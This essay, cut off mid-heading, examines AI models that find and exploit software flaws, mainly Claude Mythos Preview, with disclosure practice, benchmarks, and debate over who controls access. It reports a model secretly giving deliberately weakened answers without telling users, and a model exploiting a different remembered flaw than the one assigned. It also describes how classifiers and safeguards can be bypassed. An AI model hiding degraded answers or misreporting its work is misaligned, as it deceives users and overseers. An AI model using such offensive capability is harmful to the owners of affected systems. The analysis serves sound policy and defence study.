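# Unequal power from AI that finds security flaws, and who should decide who may use it

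## Software flaws, exploits and the AI models that find them

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Finding one used to take rare expertise. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now find flaws in large numbers and can often work out how to exploit them. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did this because such models can outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. The decision made two questions practical: whether holding such a model gives power over everyone who lacks it, and who may rightly decide who gets it.

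### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a small company sells four hundred clinics a program that lets patients read their test results online. The program checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the results belong to that visitor, so any patient can open any other patient's file. The missing check is the flaw, and it may do no harm for years because nobody has noticed it.

Then a security researcher notices the flaw. At this point it is a zero-day, meaning that the people who could fix it do not know about it and have had zero days to prepare. Others may already know about it. A thief who spotted it a year earlier could have written a short program that copies every file in a clinic. Such a program is an exploit, a working method that uses a flaw to gain access or cause an effect.

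The researcher follows coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that has handled such reports since 1988, describes six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. After discovering the flaw, the researcher reports it privately to the company, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the company does not answer. An employee confirms the report by repeating the steps on a test copy, then decides how urgent it is compared with the others in the queue. The programmers add the missing check and make sure that doctors can still open the files they need. The company then publishes the new version with an advisory, which describes the flaw and usually carries a CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Finally, the clinics install the new version.

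The change to the code is called a patch, and it protects only the clinics that install it. If three hundred install it in the first week, the other hundred are still vulnerable. In one respect they are worse off than before, because anyone can now compare the old and new versions to see what the programmers changed. Specialists call a flaw an N-day once its patch has been released, and they call the time until everyone has installed the patch the patch gap. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days.

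Finders keep a flaw secret before the patch because, as CERT/CC points out, a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. But a company that can count on endless silence may never fix the flaw, so finders commonly set a deadline. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) allow at most 90 plus 45 days between their report and publication of the details. CERT/CC knows of no formula that minimizes harm in every case.

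Real projects go through the same steps. curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and billions of devices depend on it. In the autumn of 2026, its maintainers received a report of one serious flaw. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that they brought the next release forward by a few weeks and included fixes for twenty-one lesser flaws.

### The same skill for repair and for attack

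The researcher and the thief in the clinic example do the same work up to a point. Both must understand what the program should do, guess where its programmers assumed too much, and test their guesses until one patient's login opens another patient's file. Security specialists call that demonstration a proof of concept. A maintainer wants to see one before believing a report, and Xiao and colleagues count producing one among the hardest steps toward an exploit. The skill is therefore dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm.

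Once the researcher has the proof, they can stop attacking. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, generally doesn't build exploits. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers rate a flaw as serious based on the kind of crash it causes, and assume that someone with enough patience could exploit it. The defender still has to write a patch that breaks nothing else, do the same for every other serious flaw, and get the patches onto users' machines.

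An attacker needs only the few flaws that make up one way in, but has to make that way work. This takes almost no effort in the clinic program but a great deal in a browser such as Firefox. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off compartment with few rights, and one flaw usually gets an attacker no further than that. Getting out requires chaining several exploits. The attacker must also choose targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, and searching the code helps little with any of that.

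A model can also be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, at least for a while. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which was open to the public, found 22 flaws in Firefox within two weeks in early 2026. But when Carlini and colleagues had the same model write exploits on its own, it almost never succeeded. Mythos Preview often did, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that this worried Anthropic's testers more than the model's skill at finding flaws.

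Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the same gains make a model better at writing patches. If they are right, developers who improve a model's programming will also improve its ability to attack software.

A year earlier, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argued in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that attackers would probably gain more than defenders in the short term, and recommended giving defenders early access. Carlini and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They cite fuzzers as a precedent, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws, and they did, but fuzzers are now also a standard tool of defence. The two groups differ less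 about the next few years, since Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could gain more if AI companies release their models carelessly.

### How a language model searches code

A language model can find some flaws that a fuzzer is likely to miss, because the model reads the code while the fuzzer tests it without understanding it. FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video, contained a 16-year-old flaw in a line that automated tests had run five million times. The flaw took effect only when a single video frame consisted of an extremely large number of pieces. Random testing hardly ever produces such a frame, but someone who reads the code can work out that it would cause trouble.

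Carlini and colleagues place the program and its source code in an isolated computing environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. To save effort, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or takes in raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads its file, guesses what could go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if the test fails. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. A final copy checks each reported flaw to confirm that it is real and worth attention, which filters out faults that would affect only one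 user in a million.

In the clinic program, the file that fetches test results would rank near the top. A model could set up two invented patients, log in as one and ask for the other's results.

Much of an AI model's success in finding flaws is luck, but paying for more runs improves the odds. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $50. It was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), thinks finding flaws may suit language models better than any other problem in software engineering, because the work follows patterns, there is a huge public record of past flaws to learn from, and each guess can be tested quickly.

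### From slop to real bugs

For a long time, AI-written reports of software flaws were poor. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, dates the improvement to early 2026. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (July 2026), he wrote that open-source projects could expect most of the AI-written reports they received in 2025 to be "slop". He wrote that a report received in 2026 probably points to a real bug, though it often misjudges how severe the bug is or whether anyone could exploit it.

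curl's records allow a closer look. The slop that reached the project described flaws that did not exist, sometimes in functions that did not exist either, as Stenberg recounts in a talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Anyone could generate such a report in moments, while a maintainer needed hours to be sure that it was wrong. The project paid rewards for valid reports, which gave people a reason to try their luck. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned some and shamed others in public, and none of it worked for long. In January 2026 curl ended the rewards, the Linux news site LWN reported, and Stenberg laid the blame on people more than on AI.

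That view had some merit, because good AI tools were already finding real flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, reports that curl received two pieces of obvious slop that week, but also had three confirmed flaws awaiting publication, all discovered by AI-powered tools.

By April the slop had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the number of reports to curl had doubled again, nearly all of them showed signs of AI, and the share that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16 per cent. Maintainers of dozens of other large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told Stenberg of the same trend. In May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

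Mozilla went through the same change, which it attributes to better models and a better harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. In Mozilla's early trials, models such as GPT-4 read risky code and pointed out problems, but they raised too many false alarms for the method to be useful at scale. The newer harness lets the model write and run a test, so guesses that fail it never reach a human. The test is close to perfect for mistakes in how a program handles memory, because a standard tool detects these errors when they happen. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 such reports from Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. The clinic flaw would be harder to check automatically, because nothing crashes when one patient reads another's file. A test can expose that mistake only if whoever writes it knows which patient should see what.

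Not every real bug is a vulnerability. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs that did not affect security, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it warned of. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real bug, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability, a lower share than curl's average for the year. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities, and added that curl had meanwhile become stricter about what counts as one.

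Carlini and colleagues got a better result with Mythos Preview, whose severity ratings exactly matched those of expert reviewers in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since Anthropic sends its reviewers the most serious findings, whereas 44 of curl's 45 initially had the lowest rating. The reviewers were also Anthropic's contractors, while curl's maintainers are independent. Totals of "vulnerabilities found by AI" deserve some caution until the software's maintainers have assessed the findings.

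### Unrestricted, filtered and open-weight models

How much of this ability a user gets depends on how the developer supplies the model. An unrestricted model runs without the safeguards that block offensive security work. Most customers of the large AI companies instead get a model behind a cyber classifier, a filter that reads requests and outputs and blocks those that look like risky security work. The underlying model may be the same. When Xiao and colleagues turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, some of those models built working exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview did. Because a classifier restricts the ability without removing it, the developer can relax the filter for some customers and keep it for the rest. Since October 2026, Anthropic has relaxed it for qualifying security professionals, in three tiers of access.

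Classifiers have trouble with dual-use requests. "Find the mistake in this program" reads the same whether the clinic company's programmer or the thief sends it, so a filter strict enough to stop the thief will often stop the programmer too. Anthropic expected this problem when it announced plans for new filters in April 2026, and promised that professionals whose legitimate work the filters would hinder could apply for access.

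An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are available for anyone to download and run on their own machines. A developer can release such a model with safeguards, but users can remove them. The developer can't see the requests or the answers, and can't take the model back once people have copies. The clinic company's programmer and the thief could both start using an open-weight model immediately, without applying to anyone.

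## The argument that an unrestricted model gives power over everyone else

A developer that sells its strongest model only behind a filter still has the unfiltered model for itself. In April 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *Mythos and "New Sages Unrivalled"* that for about six weeks an American company had possessed a tool that could damage critical infrastructure and government services in every country on Earth.

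The worry predates Mythos. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize control of a state. Coups have so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, and AI systems that did their work would remove that check. One danger they describe is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, though Mythos Preview does so at most in hacking.

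*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to Anthropic's model. Its main claim is that such a model shrinks the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could disrupt a country's important systems at a decisive moment.

### Five premises and what would test them

Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

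1. The model finds usable flaws in most important software.
2. It finds them faster than anyone fixes them.
3. Others cannot find the same flaws soon.
4. The holder can turn the flaws into break-ins on a large scale.
5. The break-ins give the holder lasting power.

If all five premises are true, whoever holds the model has lasting power over everyone who lacks it. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Weaker premises would still support a weaker conclusion. A holder with a three-month lead and exploits for half of the important software would not have power over everyone, but could still shut down a hospital.

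Evidence that the model can get into most important software comes mainly from its developer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when its testers asked it to. By June 2026 about 150 organisations had used the model through Project Glasswing, and according to TechSpot they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. But someone with the model may have no copy of the code that runs a power station or a hospital's billing system. The premise would look weak if independent maintainers kept finding that most reports described no vulnerability, as curl's maintainers did in November, or if long searches of well-tested programs began to find nothing.

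One could more easily measure whether flaws pile up faster than people fix them, by counting the flaws that are open at a given time and the machines that have them. In April Anthropic could discuss only 1 per cent of the bugs it had found, since most still had no patch. According to a briefing shaped by more than 250 security leaders (described in Fortune, 2026), the difficulty is deciding which flaws matter and fixing them before somebody exploits them. If patches regularly reached nearly every machine before anyone had a working exploit, the premise would be false.

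The claim that others cannot soon find the same flaws already looks doubtful. Ball expected two or three American companies to have the same capability within another six weeks, and hostile states to have it within a year or two. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But two equally good models might find different flaws in the same program, so judging the claim requires knowing how often independent searchers find the same one.

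The effect of rediscovery also depends on who finds the flaw second. A defender can get it patched, which makes the first holder's exploit useless. If an attacker finds it, the first holder's exploit still works, and both can now use the flaw against the victims.

Some people expect rediscovery to make hoarding exploits pointless. In a model by Jacob Gloudemans, discussed in a commentary published with Ball's essay, defenders find and patch flaws so quickly that anyone with an exploit must use it at once or lose it. Most powerful actors have no particular wish to attack a given target on a given day, so they stop looking for exploits. A good objection in the commentary is that an intelligence agency that would once have held an exploit for years, and perhaps never used it, might now use it before it is patched. Attacks would then become more common even as stockpiles shrank.

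To turn exploits into break-ins on a large scale, the holder of a model also needs targets, computing power and some way to stay hidden. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out attacks in several stages, which is evidence for the premise. Repeated success against networks whose defenders are watching and fighting back would be stronger evidence. If those defenders regularly detected attacks in the early stages, that would be evidence against the premise.

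People disagree most about lasting power. Small Wars Journal (2026) expects constant low-level conflict inside networks that work but that nobody can fully rely on, rather than a decisive cyber strike. The advantage would then go to whoever can keep operating in damaged systems. *The Myths of Mythos*, from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that China has already hacked tens of millions of household devices, as well as leading research facilities and critical infrastructure, and doubts that Mythos-like tools would make things much worse. But the United States still makes its own decisions, so access on that scale has not amounted to control. The premise would be stronger if there were a case of an intruder using such access to force a government or a large company to do something important, and to keep doing it.

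### Who might hold the model

How much someone could do with the model depends on what else they have and who is watching them, but the argument refers only to a generic "holder".

The developer has the fewest technical restraints. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) explains that Anthropic built Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, by adding safeguards to Mythos. If a customer asks about a risky topic, the safeguards pass the request to a weaker model. An engineer who works directly on the model can bypass them, and some engineers have to, because they cannot measure how well a model writes exploits while a filter blocks the attempt. Training the model to refuse does not restrain the developer either, because the developer can also make a copy without the refusals.

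The developer also has the computing power to run many copies, and it knows of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Ball notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to run as Anthropic's earlier Opus model, and that scarce computing power may keep future models largely inside the companies that build them. But a company has a known address, paying customers and a lot to lose, and openly attacking a power grid would probably end its business. It would be much harder to discover that a company had secretly read a competitor's plans or a regulator's correspondence.

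A few of the developer's staff could act against the company's interests. An employee with debts, a grudge or a foreign paymaster could email a handful of exploits to an outsider without having to steal the model. One reader of *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* asked how Anthropic chooses the people who see the model's findings, and whether Glasswing members who find something interesting share it. The most senior staff may be able to switch off the controls that apply to everybody else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want limits that hold even against an organisation's own leaders.

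Approved organisations have less freedom than the developer. Glasswing began with roughly fifty, including Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike. The developer can record their requests and cut them off as long as they use the model on servers it controls. It has less control over what they do with the results. A bank that finds a flaw in a free software library its competitors also use could fix its own copy and be slow to tell anyone. Each new member is also another target for attackers. Van Roo argues in *The Mythos Paradox* that a foreign intelligence service would find it much easier to break into a middling Glasswing partner than into Anthropic.

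Unlike a company, a government has trained operators, a list of targets and, in some cases, legal permission to break in. Ball writes that some of the most prized teams in American intelligence do the work that Mythos automates. Because they already do it, the model may add less to a large government's power than to a small group's. Wide defensive use could even weaken intelligence agencies. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, predicts that companies will find and patch flaws that states have secretly exploited for years, and that every agency will then rush to find replacements. An agency with a better model than the defenders have would find them first. A government can also pressure a developer, as could a faction that wants to take over the government.

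A thief could steal a login, an exploit or the model's weights. The login works until the developer notices and cancels it, and the exploit works until the victims install a patch. Stolen weights are the most serious loss, because the developer has no more control over them than over an open-weight model. The thief would still need expensive hardware to run a large model, so a state is more likely to use stolen weights than a lone criminal is.

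### What critics of the Mythos decision objected to

Prominent critics of Anthropic's decision in April objected that the company had made it alone. Few wanted it to release the model to everyone. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier accepts that Anthropic appears to be trying to act responsibly, but objects that a private company with limited staff and expertise was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. He writes that the company would miss things, and that if it missed a flaw in software that runs a hospital, the people harmed would have had no say in the decision.

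Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, made a similar complaint in an interview for *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026), saying that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He asked about the companies and countries that had no access, and called for a public agency to oversee such decisions. Wong (2026) went further in *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem*, writing that in theory the leading AI companies are governed only by their own morals and their investors. That overstates the case, because laws against hacking apply to companies too.

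Some defenders of the decision shared the critics' unease. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the limits a sensible way to buy time, but describes Anthropic as the "effective arbiter" of which infrastructure deserves protection. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but fears that less scrupulous companies will use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

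These writers describe two powers. The power to break into other people's systems depends on the premises about exploits and break-ins. The other is the power to decide who gets help with their defences. Anthropic had this second power as soon as it chose the first members of Glasswing, and would have had it even if no one with access to the model could turn a break-in into lasting control. Nolan describes businesses and governments begging for access, and the Bank of England pressed Anthropic to include British banks.

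### Power that nobody uses

On the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, Anthropic's power could be objectionable even if the company never broke into anything. Pettit rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, because a slave whose kindly master never gave an order would then count as free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one agent dominates another by having "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis", a definition quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, without having to answer for it or consider the interests of the people subject to it.

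Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains the idea with a single choice, a set of options that a person can take or leave as they wish. A patient at one of the clinics in the earlier example might have a worrying test result. She can tell her employer, tell only her family or tell nobody. Someone with an exploit for the clinic's program could read the result and send it to her employer. While that person refrains, the patient still has all three options, but she can keep the result private only as long as that person allows it. On Pettit's account, that is enough for domination.

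A promise of restraint does not change this, because whoever made the promise can break it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's work to argue the same about a future superintelligent AI. He says that people would stand to it as pets do to their owners, even if it were friendly. The domination ends only if somebody other than the holder can check the power. Criminal law does this to some extent, since a company caught breaking into a clinic would face prosecution. But the law deters only people who think investigators might catch them, and a careful intruder may leave little trace. Records of internal use that outsiders can inspect and staff cannot alter would make the legal threat more credible.

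Fable 5 is a real case on a smaller scale. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed a hidden limit. If a user asked for help developing advanced AI, the model would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. The company was interfering at its own discretion, and most users had no way to notice. Ball called it "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and other researchers were just as angry. Two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Users therefore had some power over the company, but they could use it only because Anthropic had disclosed the limit. That power would not protect them against a secret break-in.

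Pettit's account also covers the power to leave people undefended. In *Republicanism*, a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine counts as interfering with the customer. A developer that refuses a hospital the best tool for finding its flaws is in a similar position, unless it has a good reason. Anthropic had one, since every extra user adds some risk. But the hospital had no independent body that could hear its case and overrule the company.

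One might object that this standard condemns too much, since Microsoft can send new code to more than a billion computers through Windows updates and few people feel dominated by that. One difference is that Microsoft's power is visible. Customers know about it, experts examine the updates, and anyone harmed knows whom to sue. Someone with an unrestricted model could secretly reach people who have never been their customers.

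Simpson (2017) raises a deeper objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. To be free from domination by their government, citizens must be strong enough to resist it, but citizens that strong could also join together to dominate any one of their number. Similarly, an agency that could force Anthropic to hand over its records, or the model itself, would have a good deal of power over everybody's software. Simpson concludes that freedom in Pettit's sense is impossible. A more modest lesson would be to divide the power, so that whoever inspects the model's use cannot also run it.

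### The danger of giving it to everyone

Giving everyone the model to end exclusive access could be worse than leaving access exclusive, and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains why. Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. A few people among billions would want to use one, and no police force could stop them all. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventing such acts.

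*Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, by the campaign group PauseAI, calls Mythos the first model whose open release would pose a credible risk of civilisational catastrophe, because most of the world's servers run Linux and the model found ways to take control of Linux machines remotely. Bostrom counts harm as devastation only if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. No cyberattack has come close to that. But wide access could do terrible damage that falls well short of this threshold. Bengio, who objects to Anthropic deciding alone, also warns that powerful open models could prove more dangerous than Mythos.

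The chance that someone misuses the model rises with the number of holders. Suppose each holder has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.1 per cent for one holder, about 5 per cent for fifty, and nearly 100 per cent for ten thousand.

The calculation leaves out how much harm each misuse would do. If only one party has the model, its victims have had no chance to search their own software with an equally good tool. If ten thousand parties have it, many would be defenders, and their patches would fix some of the flaws that attackers could use. Restricting access therefore reduces the number of possible attackers but increases what each remaining holder can do. Wider access has the opposite effect, and an open-weight release makes that access permanent.

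Bostrom's remedies raise the same problem. Preventing every dangerous act would take very effective policing and strong global governance, and Bostrom acknowledges that a tyrant could also use these powers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing capabilities among several independent parties, which makes it harder for one of them to act alone but gives thieves more places to steal them from. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders, while Anthropic's Glasswing includes roughly fifty organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

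Fixing flaws reduces both dangers, which is why the Stimson Center wants governments to spend more on patching and resilience and less on controlling access. It also lets a developer share the benefit of a model without sharing the model. If Anthropic reported the flaw in the clinics' program and every clinic installed the patch, nobody, whatever model they had, could use that flaw against the clinics' patients.

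## From a found flaw to a working break-in

Most flaws never lead to a break-in, because finding one is only the start of an intruder's work. Suppose someone wants the patient records of a large hospital and notices a suspicious line in the program that receives scans from other hospitals. To confirm that the line is a flaw, they must make the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. Crashing the program doesn't get them the records, so they then need an exploit that makes it run their own commands. Modern systems have barriers against that, and getting past them can take a chain of several flaws. If the exploit works, the intruder controls one machine, which probably doesn't hold the records. They still have to move from machine to machine through the hospital's network while security staff try to spot them and shut them out.

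An intruder who buys a stolen password can skip every step but the last. Researchers have tested AI models on all the steps, but the tests of the early ones are much more realistic than the tests of the last.

### Finding flaws and confirming them

The old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg drew the most attention when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They are good evidence that the model can find flaws that years of review and testing missed, but weaker evidence that it can break into systems. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes the OpenBSD flaw as a crash bug, which could bring a machine down without giving anyone control of it.

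Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". The contractors agreed with 89 per cent of the model's severity ratings across 198 reports, but this did not show how often the model flagged correct code as vulnerable. Independent researchers had found that similar models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but false ones in patched code. If Mythos Preview did the same thousands of times, anyone using it, including an attacker, would need skilled people to sort its findings.

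Anthropic published part of the answer in May. It had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be high or critical. False alarms were therefore fairly rare, but the model overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. The May sample is almost nine times as large as April's and its results are less flattering, which suggests that Schneier and Lie were right to want more than the first figures. Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, because there is no complete list to compare its findings with.

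A model can also be very good at finding flaws without being much better than earlier models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the public catalogue was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. These advantages save experts a lot of time, but they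 give the holder of the model less of a lead in finding flaws than the April announcement suggested.

curl is a small and unusually well-examined program, and larger ones have not run dry. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview. Months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a security model released to approved customers in November 2026, found 81 more that nobody had known about and that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Some of these may be in code written since the spring. Even so, one thorough search by a strong model evidently does not leave a browser clean.

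### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Mythos Preview stood out more clearly at writing exploits. Anthropic gave it and the company's previous flagship, Opus 4.6, the same flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

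The 181 successes are attempts, though, and many of them used the same flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document about the model's abilities and risks, also covers a version of the test without the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. In that version, according to the summary in *Firefox 147*, Mythos Preview made some progress in 85.2 per cent of attempts but gained full control in only 4.4 per cent. With the two flaws included, it gained full control in about 72 per cent. An attacker with full control of the engine is still inside Firefox's sandbox.

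Two academic benchmarks from May 2026 are broader. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws, since patched, from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The model being tested receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a secret only someone in control of the target could reach. Another AI model checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

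The researchers first switched off the standard defences, such as placing a program at random positions in memory so that an attacker cannot know where anything is. They then switched the defences back on and repeated the attempts that had succeeded.

| Where the flaws were | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
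| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Ordinary defences therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the Mythos Preview exploits that had worked without them, leaving 45 successes out of 898, or 5 per cent. That figure probably understates what a determined attacker could do with the model. The benchmark's developers gave Epoch AI an estimate that perhaps a third of the flaws cannot give anyone control at all, and each model had only one attempt at each flaw. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours and left the defences off, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past the two-hour mark. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret through a different flaw from the one assigned. The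 benchmark counts those as failures, although they would be just as useful to a real intruder.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) used only 41 flaws, all in V8, left the engine's defences on, and gave the model the patch. They checked for sixteen separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker likes, rather than recording only success or failure. Public models routinely reached the code and crashed the engine but then got stuck. Among them, only GPT-5.5 ever got as far as running any command, on a single flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own software tools. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41, and on 21 once Cheng and colleagues included runs in which automatic prompts urged it to use all its allotted time. One of its exploits followed a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complex. An attacker who controls V8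 controls roughly one browser tab, not the whole computer.

ExploitBench supplies the patch, which attackers can also read once it is public. It is therefore a fair model of an attack on people who have not yet updated their browsers, but a poor model of a zero-day attack.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen such benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

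### What newer models have added

By the autumn several models had passed that level. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5 per cent in November. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17 per cent, but the comparison is inexact because OpenAI tested Astra on a revised set of 869 flaws and limited the length of the model's output instead of the time it took. Comparing OpenAI's models with each other is cleaner. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same supporting software, wrote 166.

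Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from September, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 in the company's security tests, and that Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5, one of its general-purpose models, had become better at identifying flaws but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Someone using a good public model may therefore find many of the same flaws as a Mythos user but be much less able to exploit them.

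Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI doubts that result. The benchmark's flaws are public, so Astra may have seen them, or exploits for them, in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a run in which Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. The score on the new version is a better measure of skill, but the ability to recall old exploits would also help an attacker whose targets are slow to install patches.

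### Getting all the way into a real product

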